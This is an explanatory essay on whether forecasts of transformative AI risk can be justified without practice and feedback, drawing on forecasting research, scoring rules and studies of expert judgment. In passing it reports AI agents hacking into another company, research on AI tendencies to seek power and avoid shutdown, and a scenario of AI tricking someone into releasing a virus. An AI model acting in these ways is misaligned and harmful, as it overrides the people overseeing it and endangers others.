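# Whether judgments about transformative AI can be justified without practice and feedback

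## What does the objection claim?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers, company heads, philosophers and professional forecasters publish judgments about when it will arrive, how likely it is to end in catastrophe, and what such systems would tend to do. Critics object that these people have never had the chance to become good at such judgments. People learn to judge by judging often and finding out each time whether they were right, and nobody has been able to do that with transformative AI.

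Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, where he works on getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. In September 2026 he wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that he thought the chance was ">10% within the next decade". Axios printed the post in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) and called it reckless not to take such people seriously, since they see models that the public has not seen, but it conceded that the warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise". MyJoyOnline added that Hubinger had not explained how AI would cause extinction. What justifies him in choosing 10% rather than 1% or 60%, and what would justify anyone else in relying on his figure?

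In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) thinks that nothing supports experts' estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and she calls such an estimate "a hunch with a percent sign". Meteorologists base tomorrow's chance of rain on physics and a long run of weather records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash come from more than a century of safety data. No comparable record of AI-caused extinction exists, so readers have only the expert's reputation to rely on. Some of the people who give these estimates partly agree with her. Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern neural-network research, puts the danger at 10–20%, but Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, quotes him as saying that anybody who offers a probability like that "is really just making a wild guess".

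### Practice, scores and warrant

A practice loop is a series of judgments of one kind, each followed by a clear result from which the judge can learn. A postal clerk who guesses each parcel's weight before putting it on the scale is in such a loop. The guesses improve after some hundreds of parcels because the clerk sees how far off each one was. A man on a pier who guesses the tonnage of passing ships but never looks it up gets repetition without results. After thirty years his guesses may be no better than on his first day, though he will probably be more confident in them.

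The clerk also has a track record, which is the list of past guesses set against the readings of the scale. When forecasts take the form of probabilities, reading a track record needs some arithmetic. One test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: events given 70% should happen about 70% of the time. A forecaster in a town where it rains on 30% of days can pass that test by announcing 30% every morning, which is honest and nearly useless. Forecasters therefore also use scoring rules, formulas that grade a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier rule squares the gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

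Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Suppose the forecaster gives 70% for rain tomorrow. If it rains, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it stays dry, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower is better, and somebody who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. Bluffing does not pay under this rule. A forecaster who believes the chance is *q* but announces *p* can expect a score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

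which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. The logarithmic rule, also in common use, takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever in fact happened (−0.36 for the rainy day above, −1.20 for the dry one, with scores nearer zero being better). It punishes confident mistakes much harder: a forecaster who gives an event 0% and then sees it happen loses an infinite amount.

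The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports that the concerned participants, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe (roughly, extinction or ruin on that scale) by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics put it at 0.12%. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within a year or so. If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts. If the century passes safely, the two forecasts will score 0.04 and about 0.0000014 under the Brier rule. Both would be excellent scores for a rain forecast, although the concerned group gave the catastrophe more than 160 times the probability that the sceptics did.

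Scoring also needs an outcome that everyone would recognise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", as Axios reported in *Amodei on AI* (2025), but no scorer could say exactly which outcomes would count. Scribner notes that some speakers use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Hubinger's statement also reached the public with two different deadlines. "Within the next decade" runs to 2036, but Shendruk at one point gives the date as 2030. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) uses "this decade" in its summary and "the next decade" in its text.

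Warrant is what makes a belief reasonable to hold, whether or not it proves true. A traveller who has read in the timetable that a train leaves at 9:10 has warrant for believing it, even if the driver is ill that day and the train doesn't leave. If the traveller had only dreamt the time, the belief would be unwarranted even if it turned out to be correct. The critics' complaint is that Hubinger lacked warrant for his 10% estimate. That could be true even if AI one day kills everyone, and if AI never harms anybody, that alone will not show that the critics were right.

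### The five steps

Written out as an argument, the objection runs like this:

1. Skill in judgment comes only from practice with feedback.
2. Nobody has had such practice with transformative AI.
3. So nobody is skilled at judging it.
4. An unskilled judgment is no better than a guess.
5. So these judgments deserve no weight.

Step 1 is a claim about human psychology, and the word "only" makes it a strong one. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) makes a related claim, that the quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and on the person's opportunity to learn its regularities.

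People who work on AI forecasting and AI risk accept much of step 2. *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*, an essay on how to train clear thinking, counts research on preventing existential catastrophe among the important work with the worst feedback loops. Its author still bets that people can learn to think better in such fields by inventing new loops and then practising hard. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* points out that nobody gets many "predict/check/improve cycles" on questions that take many years to resolve. It adds that forecasters who practise on short-term questions may pick up habits, such as expecting things to change more slowly than people think, that work over a few months but mislead them over decades.

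Step 3 follows if the first two steps hold exactly as stated. Steps 4 and 5 are less secure, because a "guess" can be a call of heads or tails or a geologist's hunch about where to drill, and an unreliable judgment can still deserve a little weight. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, acknowledges that its respondents have no known unusual skill at forecasting, which is close to step 3, but defends using their answers as unreliable but "educated guesses" that belong in a wider body of evidence. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours treats the survey similarly. It distrusts the specific numbers, partly because forecasting AI takes different skills from building it, but still learns from them that a significant fraction of researchers thought something like human-level AI was a realistic near-term prospect.

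The conclusion also applies to more judgments than the people who use it may want. If a lack of practice and feedback makes the 99.99% chance of doom that Scribner reports from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy unjustified, then the sceptics' 0.12% is unjustified too, as is the opinion of Yann LeCun, another leading AI scientist, that doom is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust, because nobody has practised judging the safe outcome either.

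### Trusting the judge and weighing the reasons

An unexplained judgment is one that a person offers on his or her own authority, while a reasoned judgment comes with premises and steps that others can inspect. Suppose a mechanic listens to an engine for ten seconds and says a bearing is going. The car's owner hears only noise, but trusts this unexplained judgment and books the repair because the mechanic has been right before. Another mechanic gives a reasoned judgment by taking the bearing out and showing the owner the groove worn into it, so the owner can weigh the reasons.

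Steps 1 to 3 bear directly on whether to trust the judge. An unexplained judgment is supported only by the skill of the person who makes it, so if that person has no skill, it has no support. Hubinger's 10%, as he posted it, is an unexplained judgment. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that a patient should prefer a doctor's reading of an MRI scan to an eight-year-old's, but perhaps should not prefer the doctor's opinion on a coming apocalypse to the child's. It also recommends judging the argument on its merits, whoever makes it.

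The first three steps are not enough to dismiss judgments that come with reasons. An apprentice on the first day of the job can point to the groove, and it is there regardless of the apprentice's inexperience. To dismiss these judgments too, critics need a strong form of step 4, that an unskilled person's verdict is no better than a guess *even when reasons come with it*. That claim isn't absurd, because the owner can see the groove and still have no idea whether a bearing in that state will last a week or ten years. Deciding how much the reasons prove may take the skill that nobody has had the chance to acquire.

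Arguments about AI depend on unexplained judgments in many places. In the Los Angeles Times's account, the case for worry is roughly that people are handing more and more tasks to AI agents, programs that act on their own, and that an agent pursuing its goal may do dangerous or illegal things, as about 700 OpenAI agents did in the summer of 2026 when they hacked into another company. Research has found tendencies in AI systems to seek power and avoid shutdown, so a much more capable system might wipe out humanity as a means to an end. Optimists reply that companies test and monitor their systems, that even a very strong AI would need people to build and control physical things, and that earlier doomsday fears such as the Y2K bug weren't realized because people adjusted and fixed the problems. A reader can inspect each of these premises, but also has to judge how strongly the hacking incident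 supports a risk of human extinction and how reassuring the Y2K example should be. Most versions of the argument don't explain how to make those judgments.

Critics do not always separate the two complaints. Most of Shendruk's essay is about misplaced trust in famous names, but she also makes the complaint about reasons, writing that a method would not help when there is nothing to plug into the equations. Narayanan and Kapoor take this complaint furthest in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, where they ask whether any of the published estimates is justified at all.

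### Dates, probabilities, conditionals and possibilities

Hubinger's figure is a probability of catastrophe, but other forecasts are about dates. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave a chance of more than 10% that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. In *AI Timelines*, he defined transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future", and he admitted that no field of experts studied the question. Definitions have since become more concrete. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* sets the threshold at the point when AI could take over if its aims were wrong, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Two forecasters who use different thresholds can name different years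 without disagreeing about how AI will develop.

A conditional claim has the form "if people build a system this way, it will tend to do that", and it needs no date. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, holds that smarter-than-human AI would be lethal and declines to name the day on which it will come. Probabilities of catastrophe usually mix a conditional claim with a date. If only AI that exists can do the damage, then

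P(catastrophe by 2036) = P(built by 2036) × P(catastrophe by 2036, given that it is built by then).

Two people can both report a 10% chance that transformative AI will kill everyone by 2036 while disagreeing about how likely it is to exist by then and how dangerous it would be. One might be certain that it will exist and think it 10% likely to kill everyone. The other might give it a 20% chance of existing and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does.

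The fourth kind of claim is that something is possible. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a research group, says in the Scripps News report *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a superintelligent system could conceivably trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also trained in microbiology, answered that building a pathogen depends on sequence, temperature and order, and that the attempt would more likely fail. His answer addresses how probable this is but doesn't show that it is impossible. Hinton has made a claim nearly as weak as Larsen's, that the chance of an AI takeover is very likely "more than 1%" and "less than 99%", as Fortune reports in *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. A range that wide is easy to defend but of little use to someone who has to decide what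 to do. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in the same Scripps News report that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Claims that something is merely possible are the hardest of the four kinds to disprove.

The lack of practice therefore weakens some judgments more than others. Dates and probabilities depend heavily on a sense of magnitude, which people normally get from seeing many cases. Conditional claims and claims about what is possible depend more on an explanation of how something would happen, which a listener can examine without asking who gave it.

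Defenders of these judgments have three main replies. The first is to offer an argument whose premises and steps a listener can check, so that belief need not rest on the speaker's skill. This directly challenges step 4. The second is to build a mechanistic model, an explicit account of the causes that produce an outcome, and calculate the forecast from measurements of those causes. The third is decomposition, which means splitting the question into smaller ones whose answers can be combined to answer the original. In 2021, Karnofsky divided his question among AI, neuroscience, economic history and other subjects, and asked, for instance, how much it would cost to train a large AI system for a difficult task. People do get results back on some of those smaller questions, so step 2 does not apply to those questions.

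## Does skilled judgment require practice with feedback?

The first step of the objection is that skill in judgment comes only from practice with feedback. Its best support comes from *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. Klein had spent much of his career studying professionals whose quick judgments turned out well, such as fire crew commanders, while Kahneman had spent much of his running experiments in which intuition went wrong. They expected to disagree when they began work on the paper, but found that they largely agreed on when a professional's intuition deserves trust.

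### How people learn to recognise a situation

Fire commanders have to act before they can lay out their options and compare them. They usually came up with only one plan, though Klein and two co-workers had guessed that they would save time by comparing just two. The commanders recognized a pattern they had learned over more than ten years of real and simulated fires, and this brought a plan to mind. They then imagined carrying out the plan to see whether it would work in that building. If it had a flaw, they changed it, and if they couldn't easily change it, they went on to the next plan.

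Kahneman and Klein explain this with a definition from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. Intuition, on this account, is recognition, and works the same way as when a child recognises a dog. The expert need not be able to name the cue. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they had no idea how. Researchers identified the cues by going through particular cases with them. A few of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

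If intuition is recognition, there must be something to recognise and the judge must have had a chance to learn it. The first condition is a valid environment, where observable cues are reliably connected to outcomes. A valid environment can still involve a lot of luck. Good poker players lose plenty of hands, but they can learn which bets are favourable. The second condition is an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, which for Kahneman and Klein means long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

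Practice with feedback isn't enough to produce skill if there are no reliable signs to learn. A stock trader sees thousands of results in a career, but if public information could predict how a particular share will do, other traders would already have used it and the price would reflect it. A fire commander facing a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding has the opposite problem. The building may well give signs of what it is about to do, but he has never had the chance to learn them. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician often had a feeling that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid, and he checked by feeling their tongues. His predictions came true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and so spread the disease himself.

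None of these people could have detected the problem from how sure they felt. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value, but the feeling persisted after he learned this. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people cannot tell a skilled intuition from an unskilled one by how it feels. Confidence often depends on how consistent the information is, so weak evidence that all points the same way can make people very confident. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that when people are 90% confident of a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time. If Hubinger feels sure of his 10%, or a sceptic feels sure of 0.12%, that is no evidence that either has the skill to pick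 such a number.

### Which tasks produce good judges

For years, researchers who studied decisions found that experts performed poorly, while those who studied thinking and memory found them impressive. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that the two groups had looked at different occupations. The decision researchers had mostly tested people such as clinical psychologists, who judge behaviour, and the others had mostly tested people such as physicists, whose problems are stable. He listed the task features associated with good and poor performance, and the AI-risk researchers Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later applied his list to predictions about AI.

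| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| the thing they judge stays the same | it changes |
| they decide about things | they decide about behaviour |
| they agree on what they are looking at | they disagree on it |
| the problem is more predictable | it is less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| the task repeats | each task is unique |
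| feedback is available | feedback is unavailable |
| objective analysis is available | only subjective analysis is |
| they can break the problem into parts | they cannot |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

Livestock judging is one of the professions in which Shanteau found real expertise. A judge assesses a young sow's body, which looks much the same from one minute to the next, and then assesses another very similar sow. In *Livestock Judges*, Phelps gave expert judges written descriptions of sows that varied on 11 features, and the judges used 9 to 11 of them. When they saw photographs instead, they generally used fewer than 3. The features tend to be correlated in real animals, which may be why a few were enough.

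Clinical psychologists were on the list of poor performers. They judge behaviour, their patients change from week to week, and they may never learn whether a diagnosis was right if the patient stops coming. Larrick and Feiler describe early studies in which practising clinical psychologists diagnosed patients no better than psychology students did. In an experiment that Kahneman and Klein recount, 29 clinicians classified 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic from their personality-test profiles. The experimenter then built an equation for each clinician that copied the weight he or she gave to each test scale. On new cases, the equations were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they were copied from. An equation contains no knowledge that its clinician lacked, but it always gives the same answer for the same profile.

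Feedback is only one of the ten task characteristics in Shanteau's list, and they tend to occur together. Livestock judging differs from clinical psychology in nearly all of them, so comparing the two can't show how badly psychologists would do if they lacked only feedback. The list also applies to tasks rather than to people, and nurses, physicians and auditors appear under both good and poor performance. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and she may not notice the limits of her skill because she does both tasks at the same desk for the same client.

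### Intuition and slow reasoning

All of this evidence is about intuition. Kahneman and Klein call a judgment intuitive when it comes to mind by itself, without awareness of the cues behind it or any weighing of them. They contrast this with effortful thinking, such as multiplying 17 by 24 or filling in a tax form, and they ask when to trust "the intuitions of professionals". They do not say whether a person needs practice with feedback before her written-out argument can be worth believing, so a critic who cites them against a reasoned judgment about AI is extending their result.

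Some of their own examples count against the extension. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, and about half the students at Harvard, Princeton and MIT gave that answer, as did up to 90% at less selective universities. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Anybody who can add can find the mistake without having practised similar puzzles. In another study, statisticians, two of whom had written textbooks, chose poor sample sizes for experiments when they relied on intuition. Kahneman and his co-author Amos Tversky advised researchers to compute the number instead of guessing. And when a player like Fischer or Kasparov found a move that other grandmasters had missed, the others could see that it was good once somebody led them through it, which suggests that checking an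 answer can take much less skill than finding it.

People can also learn from other people's feedback. After the researchers had drawn out the neonatal nurses' cues, they confirmed them at a second hospital and wrote a course that taught new nurses what to look for. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Residents, the least experienced group, did better if they first read a list of the features visible in the picture. Dermatologists and family doctors did worse with the list than with their usual way of looking. For the residents, the short list partly substituted for the years of cases that dermatologists had seen, although it would have helped them much less before their medical training.

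There are two reasons not to make too much of this. The first is that slow reasoning uses material from fast judgment. Suppose an experimenter asks one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, asks another group the same question with $30,000, and then asks both to estimate the average. Given how much the first figure usually shifts people's estimates, Kahneman and Klein would expect the two groups' answers to differ by about $35,000. Working out an average is deliberate, but the high figure brings Mercedes and BMWs to mind and the low one brings Volkswagens, so people average carefully over a lopsided sample. Similarly, a person who multiplies six probabilities to estimate the chance of AI catastrophe may multiply them correctly but have drawn all six from intuition.

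The other reason is that reasoning needs a valid environment as much as intuition does. Kahneman and Klein wrote of long-term political forecasting that "the task is simply impossible". They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Nobody in the 1880s could have foreseen how those accidents would turn out, however long they thought about it. If the arrival and effects of transformative AI depend on similar accidents, careful argument will fail to predict them just as intuition does.

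### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Kahneman and Klein based that verdict on a large study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, published in 2005. They read it as showing that highly educated experts did no better at long-term political forecasts than people who read the newspaper. Tetlock thinks readers made too much of his results. His main questions covered no more than five years, so they didn't test longer-range forecasts. But he had also asked small groups a few 25-year questions in 1988 and 1997, without expecting much from them, and by 2022 he could score the answers.

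*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of forecasts about things that change slowly and rarely. Forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 states or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power, backed by at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. A second set of questions, used only in 1997, covered 40 possible border changes and secessions. There were 13 forecasters in 1988, 4 of whom counted as specialists in nuclear proliferation, and 34 in 1997, 11 of whom did. The rest were well-educated generalists. All of them spent roughly a minute on each country.

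On proliferation, the specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and the generalists 0.057 (lower is better). When a specialist put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, the forecast was wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for a generalist. The specialists also beat a formula that always gave the true frequency of change for the period, which nobody could have known when the forecasts were made. But on borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the generalists 0.092, a difference too small to be meaningful.

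*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, grades the same kind of forecast by a measure that can be read as how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. On the 25-year proliferation questions, the specialists scored 0.97 and the generalists 0.89. Scores that high suggest that many of the questions were easy, and the paper attributes them to some mixture of easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters.

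The result counts against the claim that such forecasting is impossible, since some of these quick judgments about world politics up to 25 years ahead were good. Its implications for step 1 are less clear. Nuclear weapons were 43 years old in 1988, so no specialist could have made and scored more than a very few 25-year forecasts about them. If "practice" means practice on judgments of that kind, the specialists had almost none. But they had spent years watching weapons programmes start, stall and close, and that may have taught them which signs matter. Tetlock and colleagues expected the value of expertise to depend on whether experts could get feedback on their accuracy. But they recorded people's training and professional focus, not how much feedback they had received, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

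The study is also small. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in the period it covers, so the specialists' success at spotting new ones rests on three countries. Tetlock and his co-authors say that they biased the test by asking easy questions, and they warn against sweeping conclusions. However, to test whether luck explained the gap, they rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, and the specialists' lead grew slightly.

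In 1997 the specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the generalists put it at 13%. No nuclear weapons were used, so the specialists scored better. If nuclear war had broken out in that decade, the specialists would have scored worse, with a penalty of 3.21 under the logarithmic rule against the generalists' 2.63. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that a sudden catastrophe will embarrass the best forecasters whenever they had thought it less likely than everyone else did. Skill at judging which countries will build a bomb doesn't settle whose estimate to believe about an event that nobody has seen.

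### What an hour of instruction can do

Part of forecasting well has little to do with the subject of the forecast. Suppose somebody thinks the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year and treats each year as independent. The chance of at least one war in a century is then

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63.4%.

Adding up the yearly risks would give 100%, and a person who anchors on the first estimate may answer close to 1%. People can learn the right formula without living through several centuries. In Tetlock and colleagues' data, forecasters' 10- and 25-year answers differed by an average of 8 percentage points from what that formula gives when applied to their own five-year answers, and by 10 points from what simple addition gives. So they were somewhat sensitive to the passage of time, but most of those who began with a risk of 10% or more raised it too little.

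*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested whether teaching such rules improves real forecasts, using four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. Some volunteers, chosen at random, took a course of less than an hour that taught them, for example, to look up how often similar events have happened and to average several estimates. Their Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than those of volunteers who took no course. That is a large improvement for an hour's training, and it came from instruction in reasoning, without extra experience of any region's politics.

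But both the trained and untrained forecasters got feedback, because they could watch their questions close and see their scores. Practice also improved their accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that instruction adds something to practice, which already contradicts the word "only" in step 1. It doesn't show how much an hour's training would help people who never learn how any of their forecasts came out, and the tournament questions closed far sooner than a question about transformative AI is likely to.

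### Grading judges without the answers

If outcomes are missing, perhaps some other sign of skill can stand in for them. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, proposed one for fields in which nobody knows the right answers. A good judge should respond differently to cases that differ, and should respond in the same way when the same case comes round again. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, divides the one by the other:

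CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

In a hypothetical example, two clerks each guess the weights of three parcels twice. The parcels weigh 2, 4 and 6 kilograms. One clerk judges by lifting them. The other judges by size, but the smallest parcel in this batch is the heaviest.

| True weight | Guesses by heft | Guesses by size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 1.5, 2.5 | 5.9, 6.1 |
| 4 kg | 3.5, 4.5 | 3.9, 4.1 |
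| 6 kg | 5.5, 6.5 | 1.9, 2.1 |

Discrimination is based on how far each parcel's average guess is from the overall average of 4. The squares of these distances add up to 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 for both clerks. Multiplying by the two guesses per parcel and dividing by the number of parcels minus one gives 8 again. Inconsistency is based on how far each guess is from the average for its own parcel. The sum of the squares of these distances is divided by 3, because each of the three parcels has one repeat. This gives 0.5 for the clerk who hefts and 0.02 for the clerk who goes by size, so their index scores are 8/0.5 = 16 and 8/0.02 = 400.

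The clerk who scored 400 puts the parcels in exactly the wrong order and is off by 2.7 kilograms on average, while the other clerk is never off by more than half a kilogram. Similarly, a forecaster who gave one AI scenario 60% and another 5% every time she judged them would score very high even if she had the two probabilities the wrong way round.

The inventors of the index call a high score necessary for skill but not sufficient, and they accept that a judge who consistently picks up on an irrelevant feature can still score highly. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, tested how well the index tracks accuracy when the answers are known. They had 20 students do sums in their heads under time pressure and 12 golfers putt at a target, then ranked the participants by CWS and by how close they came to the right answer or the target. The two rankings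 correlated at 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for putting, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The golf figure is impressive because the index used only how far each ball rolled, not where the target was. Closeness to the group's average answer correlated more strongly with accuracy, at 0.70 for arithmetic and 0.89 for putting.

But these people could already do the task. The golfers had at least two years on a high-school team or a low handicap, and Weiss and colleagues excluded novices because they have hardly any skill to measure. Among such people, consistency and agreement with others are decent signs of being right, since they are all trying to do the same thing and roughly know how. In a field where nobody has learned the task, agreement may mean only that everyone has read the same essays. Even where practice exists, the index doesn't always detect it. Pauley, O'Hare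 and Wiggins, in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in various weather scenarios, and in their first study the three groups' scores did not differ significantly.

CWS is better for identifying bad judges than for confirming good ones. If someone gives the same AI scenario a 5% probability in March and 50% in April, with no news in between, at least one of those estimates is unreliable. Giving 5% both times would show that she is consistent, but the estimate could still be wrong.

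### Step 1 restated

The critics need a version of step 1 that is too strong. The evidence supports a weaker version, that *reliable intuitive judgment requires a valid environment and an adequate opportunity to learn its cues, and neither confidence nor consistency can show that a judge has had that opportunity.* This applies to judgments given without explanation, such as the bare estimates of 10% or 0.12%. It does not imply that explicit reasoning is worthless until the reasoner has practised on the same question. Reasoning also needs an environment with regularities to find, but its premises can rest on feedback that other people received while working on other problems.

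## How far does forecasting transformative AI lack feedback?

The second step of the objection is that nobody has had practice with transformative AI. This is true in a narrow sense, because no such AI has arrived yet. But forecasters might have practised on something similar enough to help, such as earlier AI milestones or other kinds of rare disaster. The strength of this step depends on how much feedback exists from such cases and how far its lessons apply to transformative AI.

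### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, assessed the task of predicting when AI will arrive against Shanteau's list of task features. By "AI" they meant a machine with roughly human mental abilities, which is a different threshold from transformative AI. The only feature that clearly favoured forecasters was that people expect some errors. The key problem was feedback, because most experts would never learn how their predictions turned out. They therefore had to rely on untested impressions of a machine that had never existed.

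The list of features gives a reason to expect bad forecasts. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a discussion guide to Nick Bostrom's book, points out that the list doesn't show how much harder it is to predict the timing of AI than of other things, or how much accuracy to expect from a given mix of features.

Armstrong and Sotala therefore also looked at the forecasts themselves. Two researchers had collected 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or, if the predictor gave one, the year by which AI was 50% likely. The experts disagreed widely, often by fifty years. Both experts and non-experts seemed to favour dates 16 to 25 years away, which accounted for 21 of the 62 expert predictions and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones. Fifteen older predictions whose dates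 had already passed without human-level AI showed much the same pattern.

A popular explanation of AI predictions, the "Maes-Garreau law", is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for this in the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. Only 12 of those fell within five years of the expected death.

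Their main finding was that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. If AI researchers give the same dates as journalists, they have apparently learned nothing from their careers about predicting those dates. This would have been good evidence for the objection's third step, that nobody is skilled at judging transformative AI.

### A misread column

The finding was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet didn't divide people into experts and non-experts. It had eight columns recording how each person had arrived at a prediction, one of which was headed "expert authority". That column was marked for 62 predictions and unmarked for 33, the same numbers that Armstrong and Sotala had given for experts and non-experts. They agreed that they had misread it.

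As far as Grace could tell, "expert authority" meant either that an expert had consulted his or her own intuition without giving further reasons, or that a non-expert had relied on what experts thought. An AI researcher who argued from a model therefore counted as a "non-expert". Some people appear in both groups, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions in one group unsurprisingly resemble their predictions in the other. Grace found only about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group, so the column tracked expertise to some extent, but she thought it too unreliable to show much about experts.

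Armstrong and Sotala accidentally made something close to a comparison of unexplained and reasoned judgments. The predicted dates looked much the same whether or not people gave reasons, but Grace doubts that the comparison shows much about whether the reasons made a difference. Kurzweil, for example, holds the same view of the date whether or not he mentions his hardware trends on a given day, so we can infer little about how he reached his view from whether a quotation includes reasons.

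AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the data from the research group where Grace worked. The cleaned version leaves out duplicates, survey averages and some entries that weren't about general AI, and adds a few predictions, for a total of 65. It also groups the people who made the predictions by occupation. One group, AGI researchers, works specifically on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of mental work that people do. The percentages below come from Armstrong's reanalysis after the correction, and the median years come from AI Impacts.

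| Group | AI 10–25 years away | AI over 75 years away | Median year, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

AGI researchers expected human-level AI 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did. The samples are tiny, though, with only 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, 6 futurists and 6 others since 2000. The years are also imprecise, because someone who says only that AI will exist by 2060 is recorded as predicting 2060, even if he expects it in 2030.

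AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* offers two explanations for why groups differ in their predictions. One group may know more than another, or people may choose their field because of what they already believe, so that those who expect AGI soon go to work on it. People who volunteer a prediction in public also tend to name dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer a survey. None of this shows whether AGI researchers or everyone else are right, or whether either group has any skill at forecasting AGI. Even the group that knows less about AI could be the better forecasters.

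The correction removes the evidence that experts are no better than non-experts, but it supplies no evidence that they are better. The assessment of the task and the wide spread of dates never depended on the misread column. Because the dates are so widely spread, many of the predictors must be wrong by decades. Armstrong still saw a preference for dates 10 to 25 years away in every group except "everyone else", although he called the data "incredibly sparse".

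### Moving the problem to where feedback exists

Armstrong and Sotala advised forecasters to break the problem into parts, build models and fit them to available data, make interim predictions, and train on related tasks where they could find out how well they had done. Kurzweil, for instance, had made interim predictions about progress toward AI that anyone could check.

They also separated progress that comes from "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. People have enough experience of grind to predict it tolerably well. Video game studios often announce release dates that are too optimistic, but not usually absurd. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers, even though they know exactly what they are waiting for, unlike people forecasting AI. A forecaster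 who argues that AI will arrive when computers match the brain's speed treats the whole problem as grind. Years of watching computer prices can make that forecaster good at predicting the speed of computers, but can't show that speed is all that is missing.

### No reference class and no theory

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster has three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability, and that all three fail for extinction by AI. The forecaster can point to how often similar things have happened, calculate the probability from a theory that both accept, or ask the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment.

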